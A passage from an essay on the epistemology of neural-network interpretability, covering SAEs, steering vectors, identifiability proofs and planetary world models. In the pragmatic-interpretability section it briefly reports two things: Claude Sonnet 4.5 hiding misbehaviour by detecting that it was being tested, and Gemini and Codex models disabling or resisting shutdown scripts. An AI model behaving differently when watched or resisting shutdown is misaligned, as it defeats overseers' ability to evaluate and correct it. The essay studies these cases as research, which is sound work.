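Later work also suggests that the choice is not simply between peaks and voids. *Massive νs through the CNN lens* (2024) reports that the densest and emptiest regions of similar maps matter most to networks that estimate the mass of neutrinos. In *Interpretability of deep-learning methods applied to large-scale structure surveys*, Aymerich, Kacprzak and Refregier (2025) removed parts of the maps and trained new networks on what remained. Networks that saw only peaks or only voids did worse than networks that also saw regions of intermediate density. This experiment shows where usable information lies, but a network given the whole map may not use all of that information.

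Yao and Hagar advise scientists to use features found in this way only as instruments, not as evidence about the world. They also want scientists to disclose how they selected a feature and to present the alternatives. The steepness count fits this advice well. The idea came from the network, and the case for using it rests on the count's measured errors.

Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, is more optimistic, arguing that an approximate explanation of a network can give real scientific understanding if researchers admit its limits and test it rigorously. In practice, this is close to Yao and Hagar's position, since both require evidence from outside the network. They disagree about how to treat a feature before that evidence is available. Yao and Hagar's caution seems right, because a cosmologist who took features as evidence would have favoured peaks in 2018, based on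 the filters, and voids in 2020, based on the saliency scores.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Yao and Hagar discuss only networks that learn from labelled examples, but they expect a similar conclusion for unsupervised methods, where choosing an algorithm also involves judgment. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are unsupervised, and interpreters use them mainly to make network claims. The meaning of such a claim depends on what a feature is. Joshi and colleagues list four definitions in current use: a single neuron, a direction in activation space, an entry in an SAE's dictionary, and a node in a circuit.

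In 2024 Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, criticised the strong feature hypothesis, an assumption that seemed to underlie much of the work on SAEs. A weaker version holds that networks represent some things as directions. The strong version adds that everything a network does consists of manipulating such directions, and that each direction has a single meaning which people can understand in isolation. If this were true, a long enough catalogue of features would completely describe the network, and safety researchers could search the catalogue for anything dangerous.

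One objection is that some parts of a computation don't represent anything in the input or output. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and a network might have something similar. The counter would be real and important, but an interpreter who looked only at the texts that activate it would struggle to identify it.

Another objection is that explaining understanding by features leads to a regress. If a network understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain how the feature understands the concept. Suppose an interpreter explains that a network recognises Arabic because it has an Arabic feature. We still don't know whether the feature responds to the alphabet or to the grammar, and we mainly wanted to know how the network recognises Arabic. Smith later judged this objection fatal to any version of the hypothesis that gives each feature a single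 meaning. The objection is strong against treating a catalogue of features as an explanation, but much weaker against the claim that the features exist, because a realist can agree that a feature needs explaining and still hold that later layers use it.

The objection that matters most in practice comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know something without explicitly representing it. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, may prefer one move to another because it searched a huge number of continuations and that move came out ahead. The preference is real, but there may be no internal variable that holds the reason for it. A network could likewise pursue a goal without representing it, as a bacterium pursues reproduction, and the goal would then be missing from even a complete catalogue of the network's features.

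This does not make Smith an instrumentalist about every feature. In the original essay, Smith accepted that researchers had found many directions that networks use. In a later review, Smith wrote that the essay should have been bolder and called the strong feature hypothesis wrong. The review describes "SAE realism" as a once widespread view that has become less common. Smith values SAEs there as approximations and tools for exploration rather than as a way to find a model's true variables.

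Smith also explains that a structure would count against the hypothesis if it clearly had a function in the network but didn't fit the model of independent directions. Researchers have already found representations that need more than one dimension. A defender could widen the definition of "feature" to include them, but the hypothesis predicts less each time the definition widens.

A related argument on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, is that features can be useful even if they aren't the basic operations of a network's algorithm. In its example, a model learns to name four kinds of object: blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs and red cubes. An interpreter who has checked twenty images could describe the model as using two variables, colour and shape. She could also describe it as using four directions, one for each kind of object, or treat each image as a separate case.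 A larger SAE might well move from the first description towards the last, since one active feature per image is sparser than two.

If the two-variable description is the true one, the four-direction description is wrong about the algorithm but still useful. A tester who finds that the model's internals behave alike within each kind of object can examine four cases instead of every possible image. Software testers do much the same when they divide inputs into classes and try a few from each. However, an account built from features that the network doesn't use will probably generalise differently from the network.

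### The pragmatic turn

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) that it had moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering", which had made disappointing progress, towards problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI. Under this approach, each project should have a "North Star", an important goal that researchers may not be able to study directly yet, and a proxy task, an objective test on current models that tracks progress towards that goal. Researchers should start with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and try complicated ones only when those fail.

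The main example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) is Anthropic's safety testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour had dropped to 0% because it had become much better at noticing when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers calculated the difference between its activations for prompts about being tested and those for prompts about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this difference from the model's activations, misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

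As a tool, this subtraction has to change the behaviour in question more effectively than simpler options do, but it doesn't have to isolate the one true feature for evaluation awareness. If two different vectors worked equally well, the underdetermination that troubles a realist would be harmless, because the team could use either vector, or use both as a check on each other.

The team's experience with SAEs had pushed it in this direction. For the first half of 2024, it mostly tried to reconstruct activations more accurately with few dictionary entries. Nanda says the team learned little from this. According to the written statement, this was because nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what a lower error would allow anyone to do. The team learned more when it used SAEs for specific tasks. They were good for finding hypotheses nobody had thought of, but simpler methods worked better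 when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

Pragmatism in this sense is a research strategy that a realist could also adopt. In a footnote, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a correct prediction about an intervention as "evidence your understanding is real". In the talk, Nanda recommends objective tasks partly because they help researchers find out whether their insights are true.

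Even the Sonnet example depends on a claim about the network. The vector may also have contained something related to misbehaviour, so that subtracting it caused bad conduct the model would never otherwise have shown. The DeepMind team doesn't think this happened, but says it is important to check. Someone who only wants to change the model's behaviour can ignore this possibility, but an auditor needs to rule it out, because the 8% is informative only if it reflects how Sonnet behaves when it believes the situation is real. The auditor therefore needs the vector's label to be at least roughly right.

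### Prediction in new conditions

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by a researcher at OpenAI, defends the older goal of understanding networks fully. Its main argument is that people who know why a method works have a better idea of when it will stop working. For example, if someone fixes a program by switching settings at random until the error disappears, the fix is fragile. The paper's argument is close to the no-miracles argument, but with usefulness in place of predictive success. If a tool keeps working in conditions where nobody tested it, there should be some reason why.

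The cosmology case gives this reply some support. The filters that Ribli and colleagues took from their network failed on realistic maps, where random variation in galaxy shapes swamps much of the signal. The team believed that the filters worked because they measured steepness, so it replaced them with Sobel filters, which measure steepness over a larger area and cope better with noise. Had the team known only that the original filters worked, it would have had no basis for choosing a replacement. At the noise level expected in the next generation of surveys, the error in Ωₘ (again × 1,000) was 14.8 with the Sobel filters, compared with 19.6 for counting peaks by height.

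The team understood the maps, though, and could have made the same repair even if it was wrong about the network. An account's usefulness in new conditions is a reason to think that some part of it matches something stable, but it doesn't show which part. A steering vector may keep working because it overlaps with the direction that matters, even if its label is wrong and half of it is irrelevant. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly argues that a realist who wants the true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out.

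It is also unclear whether anyone could reach the kind of understanding that the ambitious programme aims for. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* says that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests its author can think of, so researchers have to measure progress with weaker ones. A commenter objects that answering even one question about a network with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in it. If so, realists and instrumentalists will both work with partial accounts for a long time and need a policy for using them under new conditions.

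An instrumentalist who accepts an account of a network in van Fraassen's sense can use it to predict how the network will respond to new inputs, because empirical adequacy covers future observations as well as past ones. She only has to admit that her confidence comes from the account's record on similar inputs.

The instrumentalist can also use the rival accounts that Yao and Hagar want scientists to keep. Where all the surviving rivals predict the same thing, she can predict it too without choosing between them. In the egg and cube example, the two-variable and four-direction accounts agree about a new picture of a red cube, but they differ over a green egg. If the model has a separate variable for shape, it should register the egg as usual. The four-direction account doesn't cover green eggs, so it gives no clear prediction. Here she should say that she doesn't know, and run the test.

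This policy works less well when nobody has thought of the right rival, or when nobody realises that the conditions are new. The DeepMind team found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of problems. The team concluded from the model's written reasoning that Gemini was confused about which instruction took priority. When the prompt stated clearly that shutdown came first, Gemini always complied. But according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, other researchers later found some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. The explanation that correctly predicted Gemini's behaviour did not reliably predict the behaviour of other models in what looked like the same situation.

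Noise had a similar effect in cosmology. When Zorrilla Matilla and colleagues moved from noiseless maps to noisy ones, the share of importance in below-average regions fell from over 80% to 13% on one measure and 2% on the other, and the high peaks became the most important regions. An interpreter who limits her predictions to "similar conditions" therefore needs to know which differences affect the network. She can learn this from her past successes only for differences that have already come up. For the rest, she has to rely on a network claim, meaning some belief about how the network works.

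## The identifiability case: claims limited to what the evidence fixes

An interpreter who needs some belief about how a network works can limit herself to what all the accounts that fit the evidence have in common, instead of believing one complete account. To do that, she needs to know which accounts fit and what they share. Research on identifiability tries to work this out, sometimes with proofs.

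Joshi and colleagues argue for bringing this approach to language models. They want researchers to specify three things for any claim about a model's internals. The estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if computed exactly. The intervention class is the set of changes to the model needed to estimate it. The equivalence class is the set of hypotheses that researchers can't tell apart given everything they have done to the model so far. The estimand is identifiable if every hypothesis in the equivalence class gives it the same value.

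A paper about a model's "refusal feature", for example, could estimate how accurately a probe can read refusal from layer 12, or how much the refusal rate would change if someone altered that layer. These are different estimands, and a good estimate of one may provide little information about the other.

An equivalence class depends on what the researcher can do. In Joshi and colleagues' example, a magnetised iron filing looks and weighs the same as an ordinary one, but a researcher with a magnet can tell them apart.

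### Pearl's ladder and the refusal example

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three rungs of a ladder: association, intervention and counterfactuals. Evidence from a lower rung doesn't by itself answer a question on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the ladder with a language model that refuses harmful requests.

Association involves only observation. Researchers collect prompts, record whether the model refuses each one (y = 1) or complies (y = 0), and check whether the internal representation h at a given layer helps predict y, meaning that p(y | h) differs from p(y). If it does, they can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not yet that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it. An earlier layer might detect violent language and affect both h and the refusal by separate routes. Then h would predict refusal well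 even if changing h had no effect on whether the model refuses.

On the rung of intervention, researchers replace h with a chosen value h̃ and let the rest of the network run as usual. They compare the new refusal rate, p(y | do(h := h̃)), with the normal one, where "do" marks a value they set rather than observed. If the rate changes, they can say that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions they tested. They can't say that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, because changes elsewhere might work equally well, or that the effect will hold for a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals).

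A counterfactual question is about a single case. For example, if a jailbreak succeeded on one prompt, we might ask what change to the activations would have made the model refuse that prompt. A correct answer supports a claim about that one run. Extending the claim to other prompts requires a structural model, which describes how the parts of the network depend on one another.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic for the simplest cases. A researcher can rerun the same prompt with the same random seed, change h and see whether the model refuses, whereas a doctor can't go back and treat the same patient differently. Joshi and colleagues also raise the harder problem of deciding what to hold fixed. If later layers compensate when a component is deleted, the model may refuse as before, even though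 it relied on that component in the original run.

Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers to see how often researchers' wording goes beyond their evidence. They compared the rung of each method with the rung suggested by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates". About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the method supports. These claims are ambiguous but not necessarily errors, since a specialist may use "encodes" to mean only that a probe works.

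### Why ask for guarantees if a method works?

Joshi and colleagues accept that methods without guarantees have achieved a lot. Concepts extracted from a chess program have improved grandmasters' play, steering vectors can induce refusal, and probes can predict sentiment accurately. But they argue that such successes often don't carry over to new conditions. Edits to facts in a model have disappeared when someone paraphrased the question, and steering vectors and probes have failed on unfamiliar text. With a guarantee, the user knows which assumption to check and which failure to expect if that assumption doesn't hold.

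One example is the sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown set of concepts. If the differences are varied enough, the method provably recovers the concepts that changed, though not their order or scale. Someone who wants to use it for sentiment can therefore check beforehand whether sentiment changes in some training pairs while topic stays the same. An ordinary SAE can reach a low reconstruction error without giving its users a similar condition to check.

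Joshi and colleagues use the same argument against a purely pragmatic approach. Success on a proxy task is evidence about the real goal only if it rules out internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the goal. Google DeepMind's pragmatists could reply that they can look for such failures by testing widely. Joshi and colleagues concede that robustness tests partly serve this purpose, and that nobody has yet shown that their framework predicts failures in advance. Their answer is most convincing where a user can check the assumptions behind the guarantee, because otherwise the user must still rely on testing.

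### What predictions fix in a softmax model

At the output of a language model, researchers can work out the equivalence class exactly. The network turns the text so far, x, into a vector f(x) with M entries, called the embedding. Each possible next token y (a word or piece of a word) has its own vector g(y), the unembedding, also with M entries. The model's score for y, its logit, is the product f(x)·g(y), the sum of the products of matching entries. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

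p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens y′.

Now take any invertible M × M matrix A. Replace every f(x) with Af(x) and every g(y) with A⁻ᵀg(y), where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse. All the scores stay the same, because

(Af)·(A⁻ᵀg) = fᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀg = f·g.

Suppose f = (1, 2) and g = (3, 1), which gives a score of 3 + 2 = 5. Let A = diag(2, 0.5), which doubles the first coordinate and halves the second. Then f becomes (2, 1). A⁻ᵀ does the opposite, so g becomes (1.5, 2), and the score is still 3 + 2 = 5. But the geometry changes. The larger coordinate of f is now the first instead of the second, and the angle between f and g falls from 45° to about 27°. Another embedding, (2, −1), was at right angles to f. A maps it to (4, −0.5), which is only about 34° from the new f.

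That matrix only stretches the axes, but others mix them. If A has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), f becomes (3, 2) and g becomes (3, −2), so the score is still 9 − 4 = 5. The first coordinate of f is now the sum of its two old ones, much as the rotated autoencoder blends speech and music. So predictions alone can't establish what a particular coordinate stands for.

### Linear identifiability

Changes of this kind are always possible. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that, under certain conditions, no other changes preserve the model's predictions. Under those conditions, if two softmax models with the same M assign the same probability to every label for every input, a single invertible matrix turns one model's embeddings into the other's.

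The proof is short. Dividing the probabilities of two labels a and b cancels the sum in the softmax, and taking logarithms gives

log [p(a | x) / p(b | x)] = f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)).

If two models make the same predictions, the right-hand side is the same for both. Collect M pairs of labels and put each model's differences g(a) − g(b) into the columns of a matrix, L for one model and L′ for the other. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x) for every x. If both matrices are invertible, f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀf(x), and the matrix in front of f(x) doesn't depend on x.

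The requirement that the matrices be invertible is called the diversity condition. It needs at least M + 1 labels whose unembeddings differ in M independent directions. GPT-2 easily has enough labels, with about 50,000 tokens and a much smaller M. A yes/no classifier with M = 2 doesn't, because two labels provide only one difference between unembeddings. If that difference is (1, 0), the predictions depend only on the first coordinate of f, and the second could be any function of the input.

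The theorem applies to the final representations of models such as GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT. The two networks can differ in architecture and number of layers. So anyone who knew all of a model's probabilities on all texts would know everything about its final representation except the choice of coordinates. Underdetermination is much more limited here than one might expect from the general problem.

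*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to models that don't meet the diversity condition. It shows that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all the models that make the same predictions or in none of them. One such property is that the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". When the theorem applies, finding this pattern in one model is evidence that all the models that make the same predictions have it.

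Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, work out which common measurements stay the same under which changes of coordinates. Their results for an arbitrary invertible linear map are as follows.

| Claim about a representation | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| A linear probe can read a concept from it | Yes, with a suitably transformed probe |
| Two differences are parallel | Yes |
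| One concept's subspace lies inside another's | Yes |
| Two directions are at right angles, or have a cosine of 0.9 | No |
| One activation is longer than another | No |
| An SAE reconstructs it with a given squared error | No |

With A = diag(2, 0.5), an error in the first coordinate counts 16 times as much relative to one in the second as it did before. An SAE trained on the new activations could therefore learn a different dictionary, even though the model's predictions are the same.

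Probes and steering vectors also change in different ways. A steering vector v is added to activations, so v becomes Av. A probe w is multiplied with activations, so w becomes A⁻ᵀw. If both start as (1, 1), the same stretch turns the steering vector into (2, 0.5) and the probe into (0.5, 2), which are about 62° apart. Their dot product is still 2, so adding the steering vector raises the probe's reading by the same amount as before. The claim that steering this way raises that reading by 2 therefore holds for the whole class of models, but the claim that the probe and the steering vector point the same way holds for only some of them.

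Yao and colleagues find a related problem in work on refusal. Arditi and colleagues calculated a single refusal vector and used it in two interventions. They added it to the activations, where its length matters, and they removed the activations' component along it, where only its direction matters. Both interventions worked. Yao and colleagues don't dispute this, but they point out that the two interventions test somewhat different claims, so their combined success isn't automatically evidence for one "refusal direction".

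### Nearly equal predictions

Two separately trained networks almost never make exactly the same predictions, so the theorem would be more useful in practice if nearly equal predictions implied nearly equivalent representations. Encouragingly, Roeder and colleagues found in experiments that separately trained representations came closer to being linear transformations of each other as the datasets and networks grew and as training progressed.

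The answer depends on what "nearly equal" means. A standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio of two models' label probabilities, with each label weighted by its probability under one of the models. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small while their embeddings remain far from linearly equivalent.

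Nielsen and colleagues start with a model in which the embeddings for each label form a cluster near that label's unembedding. They make a second model by shuffling the clusters and unembeddings together, so that every input keeps its most probable label but the labels have different neighbours. They then lengthen all the unembeddings, which makes both models more confident. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between the models fell from 0.8866 to 0.0001. The linear similarity between the two models' embeddings never rose above 0.001, on a scale where 1 means that the embeddings are linear transformations of each other.

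This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its proof relies on the ratios between probabilities. Suppose both models are almost certain that a photo shows a cat, but one ranks "dog" second and the other ranks "spaceship" second. The probabilities of "dog" and "spaceship" are so small that they hardly affect the KL divergence, but the ratio between them can be very different in the two models.

Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of photos in ten classes. The "truck" cluster lay between "automobile" and "ship" in one network, and between "automobile" and "horse" in another. The two networks had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but their linear similarity was only 0.55. This is good evidence that equally successful networks can have different representations. It is weaker evidence that networks with nearly equal predictions can, because the KL divergence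 between these two was about 1.1. Their representations also had only two dimensions, which left little room to arrange ten classes. In separate tests on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

A follow-up paper, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), compares logits instead of probabilities. It proves that a small enough difference in logits does guarantee linear similarity. KL divergence gives a guarantee only if no label's probability falls below some minimum τ, and even then the guarantee is weak, because the squared difference in logits can be up to 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't be more than 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million. Even a KL divergence of 0.0001 would allow a squared difference of more than 2,000.

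The follow-up also tests distillation, in which a "student" network learns to copy a "teacher". In one experiment, the teacher learned to classify synthetic pictures of birds and to represent attributes such as crest colour so that a linear probe could read them. Students trained to minimise KL divergence classified the birds at least as well as the teacher, but linear probes on these students identified the attributes with accuracy only slightly above the 3% expected by chance. For the best students trained to match logits, probe accuracy was 17 percentage points below the teacher's.

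So an interpreter who finds crest colour in the teacher shouldn't assume that it is also in a student with the same accuracy. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of nearly equal predictions. The students trained on logits were also closer to the teacher in KL divergence, so the other students may have lost the attributes partly because they matched the teacher's predictions less closely.

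### The same skull from two networks

Roeder's theorem applies to the last representation. Earlier layers can differ more between networks. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) shows this with two networks that draw the same picture of a skull.

Each network takes a pixel's position and distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel produces the picture, which is therefore a complete record of the network's behaviour on that grid. Plotting a hidden neuron's activation at every pixel also produces a picture.

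One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing which ones would be the parents of the next generation. Its users arrived at an image of a skull without setting out to make one. Kumar and colleagues made the other network by keeping the same architecture, replacing the weights with random numbers, and training it to reproduce the skull by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method. The two final images are effectively identical.

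The hidden neurons differ between the two networks. In the bred network, left–right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network's neurons form a disorderly patchwork, and the two sides don't match until the output. When Kumar and colleagues varied single weights in the bred network, some changed the height of the mouth or made the skull wink. Changing a weight in the trained network usually distorted the picture and destroyed its symmetry. They call the trained network's representation "fractured" because it handles one regularity in several disconnected places, and "entangled" because parts that should be independent affect each other.

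Suppose an interpreter claims that a network computes the shape of half a skull and uses it for both sides. This seems to be roughly true of the bred network and false of the trained one. She couldn't tell from the output which network she has, but she could tell from pictures of the neurons and from what happens when she changes the weights.

A simple rotation is unlikely to reveal the same orderly features in the trained network. Kumar and colleagues report that its neurons contain fine, arbitrary patterns that look nothing like a skull, and that the disorder remained when they looked at the principal components of the activations and when they changed the weights in random directions. A more complicated translation might still recover the features, but the interpreter would then be supplying much of the organisation herself.

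The experiment shows that SGD can find a disorderly solution where an orderly one exists. It doesn't show how common this is in large models, which learn from far more than one picture. Kumar and colleagues' evidence about large models is mostly behavioural. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 could do both, but Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether it had learned one general procedure or just more special cases. They also think that more data might unify a fractured representation. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) tries a more direct remedy by adding a term to the training loss that rewards regular patterns like those in the Picbreeder networks. This term would be unnecessary if low error on the task were enough to produce such patterns.

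### Whether the assumptions hold and the answer is useful

The main objection to relying on these theorems is that real models may not satisfy their assumptions. The linear result requires exactly equal predictions on all inputs, but researchers can compare models only approximately and on a sample. It also covers only the last representation, whereas interpreters mostly study earlier layers. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) reports that earlier layers, including those of GPT-style models, are nearly identifiable up to rigid transformations, such as rotations, which preserve angles and distances. This would be a much stronger guarantee than the linear result. But if it applied closely to the skull networks, their hidden layers should look like rotated copies of each other, and apparently they don't. An interpreter would need to know which networks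 meet the theorem's conditions, and how close to identifiable their layers are, before relying on it.

Yao and colleagues show that the freedom is as great in ordinary attention layers as at the output. A transformer's attention mechanism sets how much one token draws on another by multiplying a query vector by a key vector. Transforming the queries by a matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose leaves every product unchanged, just as with f and g. KeyDiff saves memory by discarding some tokens' keys according to the cosines between them. But these cosines can differ between two networks that compute exactly the same function, so KeyDiff could discard different tokens' keys in each. KeyDiff may still work well in practice, but the cosines don't explain what the network computes.

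A realist might answer that an interpreter has one particular network, with definite weights and angles, and doesn't care about hypothetical equivalents. Yao and colleagues agree that the angles are facts about that network, but they attribute these facts to the weights and the training that produced them rather than to the function the network computes. To draw a more general conclusion, an interpreter has to show that the angles stay the same when the network is retrained from a different random start. This is a reasonable demand, though an auditor who has to approve a single model may not need the more general conclusion.

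The opposite complaint is that the equivalence class is too wide to be useful. If two representations count as the same whenever a linear map connects them, very different ones may count as the same in a small sample. Yao and colleagues cite a result by Kornblith and colleagues about samples with no more inputs than each representation has entries. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 entries, for instance, some invertible linear map will usually fit one network's activations to another's perfectly, whatever the two networks have learned. Interventions can narrow the class, but less so if interpreters may use arbitrarily complicated functions to translate activations into an algorithm's variables.

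Joshi and colleagues respond that how much ambiguity is acceptable depends on the task. Classifying inputs with a linear probe requires knowing the representation only up to an affine map (a linear map plus a shift), because two groups that a flat boundary separates stay separable under such a map. Steering may require knowing which subspace belongs to a concept, but not the individual coordinates within it. Editing a single fact requires those coordinates. These requirements are proposals, and they list how much ambiguity steering or editing can tolerate as an open question.

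*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines when two interpretations, rather than two representations, are equivalent, and proves that similarity between representations can help to describe this equivalence. Equivalence between interpretations is closer to what interpreters want to know, since they usually care more about the algorithm than the coordinates.

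Joshi and colleagues connect their view to structural realism, which holds that science gives us knowledge of the relations between things rather than of the things themselves. Henri Poincaré defended a version of it by pointing out that some equations survive scientific revolutions even when scientists change their minds about what the equations describe. A structural realist about a network would treat as real whatever all the equivalent accounts share and take no position on the rest. They could believe that refusal is linearly readable without believing that there is one true refusal direction.

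This restricted realism is easier to defend than realism about every feature in a dictionary, but it can leave out what someone most needs to know. For example, an auditor may want to know whether a model is pursuing a hidden goal. If one account in the equivalence class includes such a goal and another doesn't, describing the class precisely won't tell her whether the model has that goal. She will need a new intervention, or an assumption she can defend, to separate the two accounts.

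## Do accurate networks learn the structure of their domain?

Rival accounts of an accurate network can also differ on whether it has learned the structure of its domain. The network may have learned features that correspond to whatever generates the data, such as the forces that move planets. Or it may rely on shortcuts, which are regularities that predict just as well on the data seen so far but don't correspond to that structure. Researchers have tried to tell the two apart with other tests, mostly in artificial domains whose rules they know.

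### The inductive-bias probe

Planetary motion is a good domain for testing whether accurate networks learn structure, because astronomers could predict it accurately before anyone could explain it. Johannes Kepler predicted the positions of planets by treating their orbits as ellipses with the Sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force that weakens with the square of distance, and he could apply the same force law to problems that didn't involve planets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues ask whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's mechanics.

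The test relies on inductive bias, a learner's tendency to favour some rules over others when many fit the same few examples. A physicist who sees a few values of an unfamiliar quantity will try to explain them with masses, distances and velocities. A network that has learned Newtonian mechanics should also favour rules based on these quantities.

Vafa and colleagues' "inductive-bias probe" examines a network's predictions, whereas the probes in earlier sections read its activations. The experimenter proposes a "state", the set of facts that determines what can happen next. She then creates many small datasets whose outputs depend only on the state, trains a fresh copy of the network a little further on each one (fine-tuning), and compares the copies' predictions on new inputs.

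One of their simpler domains is a walker on a line of five positions, starting at position 1. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2. The experimenter assigns each position a 0 or a 1 at random, fine-tunes a copy of the network on 100 labelled examples, and repeats this with new random labels. If the network keeps track of position, each copy should give these two sequences the same label. Sequences that end at positions 2 and 4 should get different labels in about half of the copies. Vafa and colleagues score the two properties separately, as "respecting state" and "distinguishing state", because a network that always answers 1 would do perfectly on the first and fail the second.

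### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical force law

For the planetary experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It received only the positions of the bodies at regular intervals and learned to predict their next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variance. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that predicts no movement.

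The inductive-bias probe gave a very different result. Vafa and colleagues defined the state as the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and fine-tuned 100 copies of the model on simple functions of that state. The copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

They then tested force directly by fine-tuning the network on 1% of the true force vectors for the planets of our solar system, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor. In a larger experiment, they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 systems. They used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to summarise its predictions in terms of the two masses and the distance r. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r². The search returned a different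 formula for each of five samples, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁), and three of the five didn't contain the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time when applied to the predictions of a simple model that had access to the true state.

A planet's mass barely affects its own orbit, which could make it impossible for any network to learn these forces from positions. Vafa and colleagues largely avoided this problem. In the solar-system test, they rescaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit had length one, which removes the planet's mass. In the larger test, they supplied two true force values for each new orbit, leaving only the distance to work out.

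The five formulas are good evidence that the network's force predictions don't follow Newton's law, but they don't show that the network contains five other laws. All five describe the same fine-tuned network on different samples of points, and the search could build formulas only from addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials and reciprocals. If no short formula fits the predictions well, the search will return an odd formula, and probably a different one each time.

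### Kepler's network and Newton's network

Two follow-ups from 2026 investigate why the force was missing. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute this partly to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word. Neighbouring bins start training with unrelated random vectors, so the network has to learn which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues found that the best linear readout of the trained vectors recovered position with an R² of only 0.86 (1 would be perfect). Without accurate positions, they argue, the network can't compute distances or forces. This can only partly explain the missing force, because a network that predicts orbits so precisely must handle position well somewhere.

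They then trained smaller networks on raw coordinates, adding noise to the inputs so that the networks learned to recover from small errors. They also varied how many past positions each network received, and fitted linear probes for the force on the planet and the parameters of its ellipse.

| Past positions visible | Readout of force (R²) | Readout of ellipse (R²) | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
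| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | less accurate |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | more accurate |

So the network with the clearer representation of force was the worse predictor. Anyone who chose between the two by predictive success would have picked the one that seems to continue an ellipse. Orbits in this domain really are ellipses, so it would also be misleading to call the ellipse a mere shortcut. A domain claim therefore has to name the structure the network is supposed to have learned, because "it has learned the structure of planetary motion" could be true if the structure meant is the ellipse but false if it is the forces.

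The result for two positions may also be partly built in. Over a short time step Δt, the motion of a planet with acceleration a satisfies

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)(Δt)².

Suppose a body moves along a line from 10 to 12. Without any force it would coast to 14, so a network that correctly predicts 13 has in effect allowed for a pull of −1. If the two inputs and the prediction can all be read linearly from the activations, the pull can be too, however the network arrived at its prediction. A high R² for the components of the force is therefore weak evidence that the network works by computing forces. This doesn't explain why the strength of the force was also readable, since strength isn't a linear function of the components. Liu and colleagues fitted probes but didn't rerun the inductive-bias probe, so they haven't shown that their two-position network would use force when it learned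 a new task. They speculate that such a network would handle unfamiliar kinds of motion better.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, fine-tuned planetary networks to predict forces, using 25 labelled points per orbit. They measured the cosine between the predicted and true force directions, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. A standard network averaged 0.34, and the best variant averaged 0.54. That variant received positions relative to the star, and its training also encouraged each body's representation to change consistently from one moment to the next. Each figure comes from a single pretrained network, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

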